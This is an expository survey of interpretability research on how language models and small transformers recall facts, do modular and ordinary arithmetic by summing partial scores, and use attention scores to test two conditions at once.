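Relation heads raise the logits of many possible answers, largely regardless of the subject. The MLPs do the same for an even wider range of answers. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the tokens the MLPs raised most included the names, or the beginnings of the names, of Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia, and the MLPs did not raise "France" more than other countries.

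A single mixed head adds together contributions from the subject and the relation. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one such head added 0.40 to "basketball" from the subject tokens, more than to any other word. From the relation tokens, it added 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". "Basketball" had the highest total, 1.43, and "games" had 1.35.

### Evidence for separate contributions

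If subject heads work independently of the relation, they should also promote attributes that the prompt doesn't ask about. Chughtai and colleagues found this effect, which they call misfiring. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still significantly raised the score for "basketball".

Answers that fit only the subject or only the relation also rank high in the model's final output. For the Colosseum prompt, the top three were "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome", in that order. For the Eiffel Tower, they were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris". The pattern is weaker for other prompts. For England's capital, the highest-ranked wrong capital on the paper's list was 36th, and the highest-ranked other fact about England was 220th.

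They tested the relation heads by patching, which means replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt. For a given relation, they patched the five most important relation heads with their outputs from a prompt about a different subject. If these heads carried information about the subject, performance should have dropped sharply. For sports, it did not drop on average. For countries, the log-probability of the right answer stayed about the same, but the logit difference between the two subjects' answers shrank slightly.

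They also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits while leaving its effects on later layers in place. This avoids self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a missing component. On the country prompts, the model's loss (its average error) rose by 250% without the subject heads and by 710% without the relation heads. Other relations depended less evenly on the two sets of heads. Removing the subject heads raised the loss on sports prompts by only 17%, and removing the relation heads raised the loss on questions about nutrients by only 11%.

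These removals show that each mechanism matters, but removing a conjunction detector would also raise the loss. The misfiring and patching results are better evidence of addition because they show whether one mechanism's output depends on the other half of the prompt. The intervention tests for telling addition from AND check the same thing.

### Selection and leaking information

They kept a prompt only if the correct attribute was among the model's ten highest logits, and it usually ranked first. This filter suits a study of how recall succeeds, but it leaves few examples of the mistakes an additive model should make, such as answering "Rome" when the subject scores are too strong. The dataset also consists mostly of common, clear-cut answers such as countries and sports, which are easier to see in the output of a single head. They report that the additive account still held for rarer kinds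 of words, but that individual components often gave weaker signals.

A more serious problem is that attribution by source token shows which token a head reads from, but the information may have come from an earlier token. The subject comes first in these prompts, so the relation tokens can pick up facts about it in earlier layers. To check this, they blocked attention to the subject from every relation token except the last, and looked at how mixed heads ranked the correct answer when reading from the relation. For the Colosseum, one head's ranking of "Italy" fell from 1st to 78th. Over 18 cases, the average fall was 167 places but the median was only 2. Nearly all of the average comes from one head that had already ranked "India" below 22,000 other tokens for the Taj Mahal.

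In the larger Pythia-6.9b, information about the subject leaked into the relation heads through the relation tokens. One head read only from the relation tokens, yet it could output "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head raised the scores of the same set of sports for every player. The tenfold rule classifies this as a relation head, even though its output depends on the subject. The researchers concluded that larger models probably use more sophisticated circuits.

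### Adding answers or extracting one

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier account, based on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, in which the model selects a fact instead of adding up candidates. In this account, early MLPs gather facts about the subject at its last token, information about the relation moves to the final position, and attention heads there use the relation to extract only the requested fact.

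Blocking attention from the final position to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35–45%. Information about the relation reached the final position in earlier layers than information about the subject. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's output had the model's eventual answer as its top token. In the subject's representation, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention was not just copying the top token from there.

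This evidence fits both accounts. Geva and colleagues decoded the output of a whole attention layer, which is the sum of all its heads. If one head in a layer raised "Rome" and "Italy" and another raised "Italy" and "Spain", the layer's top token could be "Italy" even if no single head selected it. Blocking either the subject or the rest of the prompt cut the 68.2% figure to about 30%, as we would also expect from addition. The accounts differ on whether the relation changes what a head reads from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all for facts about countries.

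Both designs can work in principle, as two theoretical constructions show, but these don't establish which design a trained model will learn. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a model with a single attention layer in which one head outputs the sum of all attributes of the requested type, and another filters out those that don't belong to the subject. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a model with one head per relation. In each head, the relation token attends to the subject if the prompt contains that head's relation, and to itself otherwise.

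### Newer models

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) summarizes earlier work on factual recall as showing several mechanisms that combine additively. Popovič and Färber trained linear classifiers to tell which of five relations a text expressed, using attention-head outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy was about 90% with the heads' full outputs, but 65% with only the part that came from the subject's last token. Most of the usable information about the relation therefore came from elsewhere in the prompt, as expected if subject and relation contribute separately. But 65% is still far above the 20% expected by chance. One simple explanation is that some kinds of subject go with some relations. Another is that the subject token had already picked up the relation, since these prompts showed the sentence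 with blanks before naming the subject. It is also possible that the relation affects what heads read from the subject.

Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to combine a subject with a type of answer. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes its response to "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model first identified the state as Texas, then predicted "Austin" from two features, "say a capital" and "Texas". Both features lead to "Austin", but this does not show whether their effects simply add.

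Direct logit attribution may miss much of the relation's influence. *Beyond Importance* (2026) measured how strongly a model's output responds when a component's activity comes from a different prompt. For the first MLP layer, the score was 0.214 when the other prompt differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when it shared the subject, and 0.081 when it shared the relation. This layer therefore mostly carries the relation, while a late attention layer mostly carries the subject. Direct logit attribution ranked the first MLP layer 11th of 24 component groups and the new method ranked it 1st, presumably because the layer affects the output mainly through later layers.

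In newer models, the MLPs also do more than raise every possible answer. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct list three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. Attention brought information about the subject to the final position, where MLPs used it to raise the logits of all three answers, including those the model had already given. Later layers lowered the logits of the answers already given. This is addition with negative terms, but the terms aren't independent, because the MLPs amplify a suppression signal from attention. The study again covers only successful attempts, which made up 15% of Llama's attempts at the film lists and 11% of Mistral's.

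Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested addition more directly. They gave four models prompts about facts that change over time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families. Information about the year can reach the final position directly, or it can first reach the subject tokens, where the model forms a representation of Ronaldo in 2010. The researchers allowed the model to use one route, both or neither, and measured the logit of the right answer minus that of an answer for another year. In three models, the gains from each route alone added up to within 5% of the gain from both together, and in the fourth the sum was 7% lower than the gain from both.

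This is good evidence that the two routes add, but not that the subject and the relation add, because both routes carry the same information, the year. Within the subject route, the year and the subject do not simply add. If the year added the same vector to every subject, a vector estimated from other subjects should work for Ronaldo too. Such estimates had at most about a quarter of the effect of the subject's true representation for that year, so most of what the model uses is specific to the pair of subject and year. The direct route isn't entirely linear either. When the researchers transferred the final position's reading of the year from one prompt to another, it recovered 37–49% of the difference in the logit margin, but almost none if they prevented the MLPs from responding.

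Niwa and colleagues also found much more of the selective reading that Geva and colleagues had proposed. Changing the relation altered which heads read from the subject far more than changing the year did. They then removed what the heads read from the subject in the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation. This changed the model's top answer in 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for comparable random heads. Relation heads may also add candidates of their own, which the experiment did not test. But the output of the heads that read from the subject also depends on the relation, and a sum of two independent sets of scores leaves out that dependence.

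In a related experiment, *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) varied the subject and kept the relation fixed by asking Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct which continent a country is in. For pairs of countries such as Kenya and China, it isolated a direction that reflected which country the question named, after removing the directions that distinguished continents. Reversing the model's state along this direction changed both the answer and the information about continents that formed in later layers. Later contributions can therefore depend on earlier ones at the same position, but the experiment can't show whether the subject and the relation add. Results also varied between models, and Llama showed no sustained effect of this kind in a version with two countries in each prompt.

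*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found multiple equivalent computation paths for retrieving the same fact, often skipping layers, though it is unclear whether models use all of them in normal operation. If they do, a model could still recall a fact after losing a component that normally helps to retrieve it, which would make the component look less important than it is.

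## Arithmetic as a sum of partial rules

Networks that do arithmetic, like those that recall facts, seem to add up scores from parts that could not reliably find the answer alone. This is harder in arithmetic, because "Italy" had only a few plausible alternatives, each of which fit half of the prompt, while 226 − 68 has hundreds of possible answers and a near miss is still wrong. The evidence for this summing is strongest in small networks trained on a single task, where researchers have recovered nearly the whole computation.

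### Angles and frequencies

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized those pairs. It learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump called grokking.

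The trained network places the numbers around several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn. The embedding supplies the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and likewise for b. To add the numbers, the network adds their angles, using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

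sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The attention and MLP layers compute these two quantities. A linear map then turns them into a score for each candidate answer c, cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The final logit is a weighted sum of these scores over the frequencies:

ℓ_c ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

The network therefore multiplies within a frequency and adds across frequencies. It needs the multiplication for the same reason that a + b can't equal AND. If wa and wb are each about half a turn, cos(w(a + b)) is close to 1 on the inputs (0, 0) and (a, b) and close to −1 on (a, 0) and (0, b), and no sum f(a) + g(b) can match that pattern. After this nonlinear step, addition is enough to combine the frequencies. Softmax turns this sum into a product of the distributions that the frequencies would give separately, as in a product of experts.

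Nanda and colleagues found that the network relied on five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula above, with five fitted weights, explained 95% of the variance in the logits. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activity. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

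A later experiment shows that the network's accuracy depends on the nonlinear step. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer ReLU network to add modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to 4.1%, roughly chance for 23 possible answers, when the neurons passed their input through unchanged.

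The same mechanism can handle multiplication. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. For example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. Earlier researchers had found multiplication networks hard to interpret because they seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few frequencies remain if one reorders the numbers by exponent.

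### An example modulo 7

In the example 3 + 5 modulo 7, the correct answer is 1. The table gives the score of each candidate from the three distinct frequencies that exist for this modulus.

| Candidates | Distance from the answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
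| 3, 6 | 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4, 5 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the best wrong answers. Frequency 2 alone gives the same margin, but adding the two raises it to 1.60 because they have different runners-up. The runners-up for frequency 1 are 0 and 2, which frequency 2 scores below zero, and those for frequency 2 are 4 and 5, which frequency 1 scores very low. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer has the same score and the margin is 3.5.

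The margins are much tighter modulo 113. A single frequency separates the right answer from the nearest wrong answer by only 0.0015, so a little noise could reverse their order. If the five frequencies in the network had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answers, 16 away from it in either direction, would score about 2.59. Larger weights increase the gaps between scores, so softmax can make the wrong answers as improbable as training requires.

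### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the procedure above the "clock" and described a second one, the "pizza". They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with normal attention and others with attention fixed to weight every position equally. The clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which normal attention can do. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two embeddings before the neurons act on them.

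Adding or averaging two points on a circle gives a point inside it, halfway between them. Its direction is half the sum of the two angles, or exactly opposite, and its distance from the center is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The neurons must then double the angle, which they can do with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

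The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor makes the circuit's whole contribution small when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but for nearly opposite pairs the signal is so weak that small errors in the computation can outweigh it.

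Zhong and colleagues tested one pizza network by keeping only some of its circles. It answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with six. On a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

Two later papers suggest that clock and pizza networks differ much less than it seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), reports that in both kinds of network a neuron in the first MLP layer mostly receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks. Those with adjustable attention, which were supposed to be clocks, had almost the same internal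 geometry as the pizzas. Even the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published showed the filled disc of a pizza instead of the circle expected of a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

This account moves the multiplication from attention to the neurons but keeps the same sum over frequencies. Both revisions also concern small networks trained only on modular addition, so they don't settle what a language model does.

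### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues compare the sum over frequencies to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which describes how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Two remainders are always enough to identify a number in this range, because 7 and 13 have no common factor and the range contains 7 × 13 = 91 numbers.

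A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split in this way. Instead, each frequency gives an approximate version of a remainder, with high scores for a set of candidates spread across the number line and low scores for the rest. When the scores are added across frequencies, the candidate in all the high-scoring sets gets the highest total.

Their theorem shows how many such sets a network needs. For a given wrong answer, each randomly chosen frequency contributes a roughly random value between −1 and 1, so the chance that all the values are high falls exponentially as frequencies are added. There are n − 1 wrong answers to exclude, so the required number of frequencies grows only with log n. More exactly, with m random frequencies of equal weight, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

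m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Six frequencies are enough for a margin of 0.1m with a probability of at least 90% when n is 113, and nine are enough when n is 10,000. McCracken and colleagues confirmed the logarithmic growth in trained networks over a wide range of moduli. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which uses every available frequency. He and colleagues trained such a network with a modulus of 23, and it used all 11 frequencies.

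Training can also change how widely a network spreads its computation across frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks trained with different learning rules on arithmetic modulo 31. Both relied on a small set of frequencies, but one spread its dependence over more of them.

### When mistakes cancel

The circuits can be compared to voters. In one informal version of this comparison, each circuit is wrong on about a third of inputs, but the circuits' mistakes are mostly unrelated, so the total is right. The isolated circle in the pizza network was wrong more often, on about two thirds of inputs.

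Trained networks reach 100% accuracy with a handful of frequencies because the sum reflects how strongly each circuit supports an answer. When a pizza circuit is unreliable, its factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is small, so it adds little to the sum. A simple majority vote would be less accurate. If five independent circuits each picked the right one of two options with probability 2/3, the majority would be right only 79% of the time. With seven circuits, it would be right 83% of the time.

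This only works if the circles don't all give a weak signal for the same pair of numbers. The three main circles in the pizza network of Zhong and colleagues had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 2, the factors are 0.24, 0.95 and 0.03, so most of the signal comes from the second circle. For two that differ by 10, they are 0.93, 0.03 and 0.13, and nearly all of the signal comes from the first. The network also formed three other circles, each of which works best on the pairs where one of the main circles fails. They made little difference to the finished network, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that they mattered more earlier in training.

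Independence is a matter of degree. If k voters have errors of equal variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ²(r + (1 − r)/k).

Adding voters shrinks only the second term. With r = 0.2, a fifth of the original variance remains even with an unlimited number of voters.

He and colleagues found an error of this lasting kind. They analyzed a version of their network whose neurons square their input. For inputs x and y, a neuron's contribution to candidate j contains the useful signal cos(w(x + y − j)) and two other terms, which depend on how far the neuron's wave is shifted along the number line. Neurons with the same frequency have shifts spread evenly around the circle, so those two terms cancel when the network adds the neurons together. But every contribution is also multiplied by cos²(w(x − y)/2), which is the same for all of these neurons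 and so does not cancel. Multiplying it by the signal gives

½ cos(w(x + y − j)) + ¼ cos(w(2x − j)) + ¼ cos(w(2y − j)).

Every frequency therefore also supports two other answers, 2x and 2y. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the right answer is 11, but the sum over all frequencies also has false peaks at 6 and 16. Each false peak adds half as much to its logit as the true peak does. More neurons would raise all three peaks in the same proportion. The network still answers correctly because the true peak is higher, and larger weights can make the gap as wide as needed. If some other disturbance lowered the true peak, 6 and 16 would be the most likely mistakes.

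The false peaks come from giving a neuron the same shift for both inputs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a ReLU network in which each neuron has two independent random shifts, one for each input. It proves that the probability of a correct prediction approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. With independent shifts, the dependence on x − y also averages out, so there are no false peaks.

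Mistakes can also be correlated across frequencies. In the network with a modulus of 113, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 away from the right one, because frequencies 14, 35 and 42 all score them almost as high as the right answer, at 0.99, 0.96 and 0.94. Frequency 41 adds 0.34, and only frequency 52 counts against them, at −0.65. With equal weights, removing frequency 52 would reduce the right answer's margin over them from 2.41 to 0.76. A frequency's importance therefore depends on which mistakes the others share, as well as on how often it is right by itself.

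### Heuristics for ordinary arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. Every number was a single token, so the model produced its answer in one step instead of digit by digit.

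To find the relevant parts, they replaced each component's output, one at a time, with its output on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. In Llama3-8B, only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied information from one number or from the operator to the final position. The MLPs in the second half of the model then produced the answer there. A linear classifier could read the answer accurately from the model's internal vectors only at that position, from layer 16 onward.

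They then patched individual neurons. When they kept about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, and set the rest to their average activity, this reproduced most of the model's behavior on an operation. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation mattered only for that operation.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each of these neurons' activity for every pair of numbers, and many showed patterns that a person could recognize. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to a number's range, to whether it was even, or to its digits. Neurons that responded to only one of the two numbers often passed information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.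 They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

An invented example shows how the heuristics can single out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, if each adds 1 to the logits of the numbers that fit it:

| Heuristic | 158 | 168 | 156 | 161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 140 and 165 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

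No single heuristic determines the answer, but only 158 fits all four. Every number that ends in 8 is even, so the third heuristic is redundant and can't help separate 158 from 168.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by switching off all the neurons that matched one heuristic. On prompts to which the heuristic applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other prompts. We would expect this partial loss if several heuristics support each answer. Some neurons also didn't respond to every prompt that fit their pattern. The researchers then chose neurons for each prompt, using only the heuristics that should apply to it. Switching these off reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from other heuristics. In a version of this test on training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought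 accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint they examined.

Prompts that Llama3-8B answered incorrectly had more neurons with matching heuristics, on average, than those it answered correctly, so a shortage of heuristics did not cause the mistakes. But these neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower, because they were less active or favored the right token less. People defined the heuristic types by judging which patterns look meaningful, so other researchers might divide the same neurons differently. A model that reads and writes one digit at a time might not do arithmetic this way.

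### Rough size and last digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku combines two rules of this kind to add 36 and 59, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One path estimates that the sum is around 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together, the two paths give 95.

Each path can be imprecise because the two rule out different wrong answers. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the size estimate only has to narrow the sum to a range of ten. As an invented example, suppose the candidates are the 199 possible sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, all starting with equal logits. One path adds 6 to the logits of 88 through 97, and the other adds 6 to the logits of every number that ends in 5. The first path alone would give 95 a probability of about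 10%, the second alone would give it about 5%, and both together would give it about 93%.

As in modular addition, the parts of this sum are not themselves sums of separate scores for each input. The last-digit path needs a conjunction, because adding separate scores for features such as "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" can't produce the right last digit for every pair. The model could then combine the paths by addition, although a feature that responds to both the size and the last digit could produce the same answer.

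This evidence is less direct than patching the original model alone. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains that the method traces computation through a replacement model, which swaps the MLPs for more interpretable components trained to imitate them. The traced circuit can therefore differ from the one in Claude.

### Heuristics or circles

Other researchers have also found the circles of modular addition in language models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that MLPs mainly use low frequencies to approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly use high frequencies to compute properties such as whether the answer is even. Nikankin and colleagues objected that this work used models with extra training on arithmetic, and that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism.

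Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, then examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a generalized helix, which combines circles with a line for overall size. Interventions showed that addition and subtraction depend strongly on this helix. They propose that the models add by rotating it, as in the clock algorithm, which is a more orderly mechanism than a bag of heuristics.

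The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A slow wave along the number line is high over one long range, so a neuron that responds to it can look as if it implements a range heuristic. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers separates even from odd, and waves that repeat every 10 can identify the last digit. Both accounts allow the final answer to come from a sum of partial scores. They differ on whether the neurons use one shared, organized representation or implement many unrelated rules.

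Goodfire's more recent *a geometric calculator* supports a shared representation in Llama 3.1 8B. It reports that the model finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, using circles to represent each number. The model therefore seems to reuse its machinery for ordinary addition instead of learning separate rules for months.

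A shared representation would make voting less reliable, because the heuristics' errors would be less varied and cancel less often than if the heuristics were unrelated. If many range neurons get a number's size from the same circle, an error in that circle shifts all their votes in the same direction, and adding more neurons doesn't help. The last digit could still be right, because it depends on waves with shorter periods. The model would then tend to miss by a multiple of 10, answering 148 or 168 instead of 158.

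## Attention scores that test two conditions at once

The last-digit rule in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition depends on the combination of two numbers at different positions in the prompt, so adding a separate score for each number cannot reproduce it. Attention heads suit such rules because they multiply signals from an earlier position by signals from the current one to set how much they take from the earlier position. The product of two signals is zero unless both are present.

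### The score as a sum of products

A head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position, and a key vector from the stream at each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with a key is the attention score for that position, and softmax turns the scores into the weights of the head's average. If xₜ is the stream at the current position t and xᵢ is the stream at an earlier position i, the score is xₜᵀMxᵢ. The matrix M combines the head's query and key matrices and, in most models, a constant scaling factor.

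Writing each stream as a sum of feature directions, x = Σₖ fₖφₖ, and multiplying out gives

s(t, i) = Σⱼ Σₖ fⱼ(t) fₖ(i) wⱼₖ, where wⱼₖ = φⱼᵀMφₖ.

Each term in the attention score pairs a feature j at the current position t with a feature k at the earlier position i. When features are either on (1) or off (0), the product fⱼ(t) fₖ(i) is the AND of the two, and wⱼₖ is how much the pair raises or lowers the score. If either feature is absent, the product is zero however strong the other is, whereas the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) can respond to one strong feature alone.

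The streams can also contain constant parts, so some terms depend on only one of the two positions. A term that depends only on the current position adds the same amount to every score and cancels in the softmax. A term that depends only on the earlier position doesn't cancel, so it makes the head favor certain tokens regardless of what is at the current position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the constant part of some heads' queries raises the scores of names in general.

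For a fixed query, the attention score is a weighted sum of the earlier token's features. A head therefore can't give a token extra score for having two features together, beyond what each feature adds separately, unless a previous layer has already combined them, for example in a neuron.

### Two matches in one head

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude a text that mentions visiting "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which Claude continues with "Sue". In the heads that attend from the second "Mary" back to "Sue", two pairs of features contribute separately to the attention score. The first pair is "Mary" at the current position and "the token after 'Mary'" at the earlier one. The second is "name of an aunt or uncle" at both positions. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little.

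If the first match adds a to the score and the second adds b, the token's weight before rescaling is exp(a + b) = exp(a) exp(b), so the effects of the two matches on the weight multiply. In the invented example below, the text also mentions an Aunt Sally, and each match adds 2 to the score.

| Earlier token | Follows "Mary" | Names an aunt | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
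| Sue | 2 | 2 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.87 |
| Sally | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.12 |
| garden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

This is the same arithmetic as in a product of experts, except that the candidates are earlier tokens instead of next words.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) used interventions to test attention that depends on two matches at once. The researchers trained a single attention head on an artificial task. Each of 16 items carried two hidden codes and a label, and a selector carried the two codes of one item. The head had to find that item and report its label, which it did with 99% accuracy in most settings. To find where the head stored the first code, the researchers averaged the products of queries and keys that matched on it, then subtracted the same average for keys that didn't match, while holding the second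 code fixed. Swapping both codes between the keys of two items moved all the attention from one item to the other. Swapping random parts of the same size moved much less.

They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. The prompts listed nine objects in boxes, such as "the jam is in box Z", and asked which box held a given object. A model can find the answer by the object's identity or by its place in the list, since the second object is in the second box mentioned. In the heads they examined, each cue had its own part of the query and key vectors, usually two or three dimensions for order and nine or ten for identity. Swapping one cue between the correct box and another box moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. We would expect this if the scores for the two matches are added, because after a single swap each box matches on one cue.

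Lee and colleagues also split each score into a part from order, a part from identity and a remainder. The three parts add up to the score for any such split of the query, so the swaps are better evidence that the head uses both cues. But the split can reveal partial matches that the final attention weights hide. In one prompt, the order part wrongly favored box B and the identity part wrongly favored box A. Researchers have to choose the features in advance to use this method. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) also look for low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a token.

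### Partial matches and default tokens

Softmax only compares scores with each other, so a head has no fixed cutoff for a match. If "river" replaces "Sue" in the table, the scores become 0, 2 and 0, and "Sally" gets a weight of 0.79, nearly as much as the full match had before. Doubling every score would raise that weight to 0.96. A ReLU neuron that detects the conjunction would go from 1 to 0 after the same replacement. On some tasks, attending to a partial match may be a reasonable guess, but it does harm when the head should contribute nothing.

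One remedy is a default token with a fixed score between those of a partial and a full match. Many models begin every text with a special token that can serve as this default. With a score of 3, it would take 24% of the attention when "Sue" is present, leaving "Sue" with 66%. When "river" replaces "Sue", it would take 68% and leave "Sally" with 25%. If the vector the head takes from the default token is close to zero, the head adds little when there is only a partial match.

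*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a working transformer. Its programs contain selectors, which are conditions on pairs of positions, such as "the earlier token equals the current one". For each selector, the compiler builds a matrix that gives a score of 1 to the pairs that satisfy it and 0 to the rest. The compiler doesn't combine selectors that read different variables, but the paper shows exactly how a head could in theory. Adding the matrices of two selectors gives 2 where both hold and at most 1 elsewhere. Suppose the default token has a score of 1.5 and a constant multiplies every score by 100. A full match then has e⁵⁰ times the weight of the default token, which has e⁵⁰ times the weight of a partial match, so the head would compute AND almost perfectly.

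Reversing the sign of a selector's matrix gives NOT, and adding two reversed matrices gives NOR (neither condition holds), each with a suitable score for the default token. NOT and AND aren't enough to build every other operation here, although they are in ordinary logic, because the sum for AND has the scores 0, 1 and 2. Only the softmax turns these scores into a yes or no, and a further operation would have to start from the scores.

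For OR, a token should count as a match if it meets one condition (a score of 1) or both (a score of 2), and a default score of 0.5 is below both scores. But multiplying the scores by 100 gives a token that meets both conditions e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a token that meets only one. If both are present, the head gives almost no attention to the token that meets only one condition, even though it also satisfies the OR.

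Lindner and colleagues prove that no other choice of matrix avoids this in general. Their proof assumes that the two selectors read four separate variables, two at the current position and two at the earlier one, and that a correct OR gives every selected token equal weight. Under these assumptions, a matrix can compute OR only if one selector is constant or if each selector splits into a test of the current token alone and a test of the earlier token alone. For example, "the earlier token is a noun and the current one is a verb" splits this way, but "the two tokens are equal" doesn't. They leave open whether OR is possible when both selectors split.

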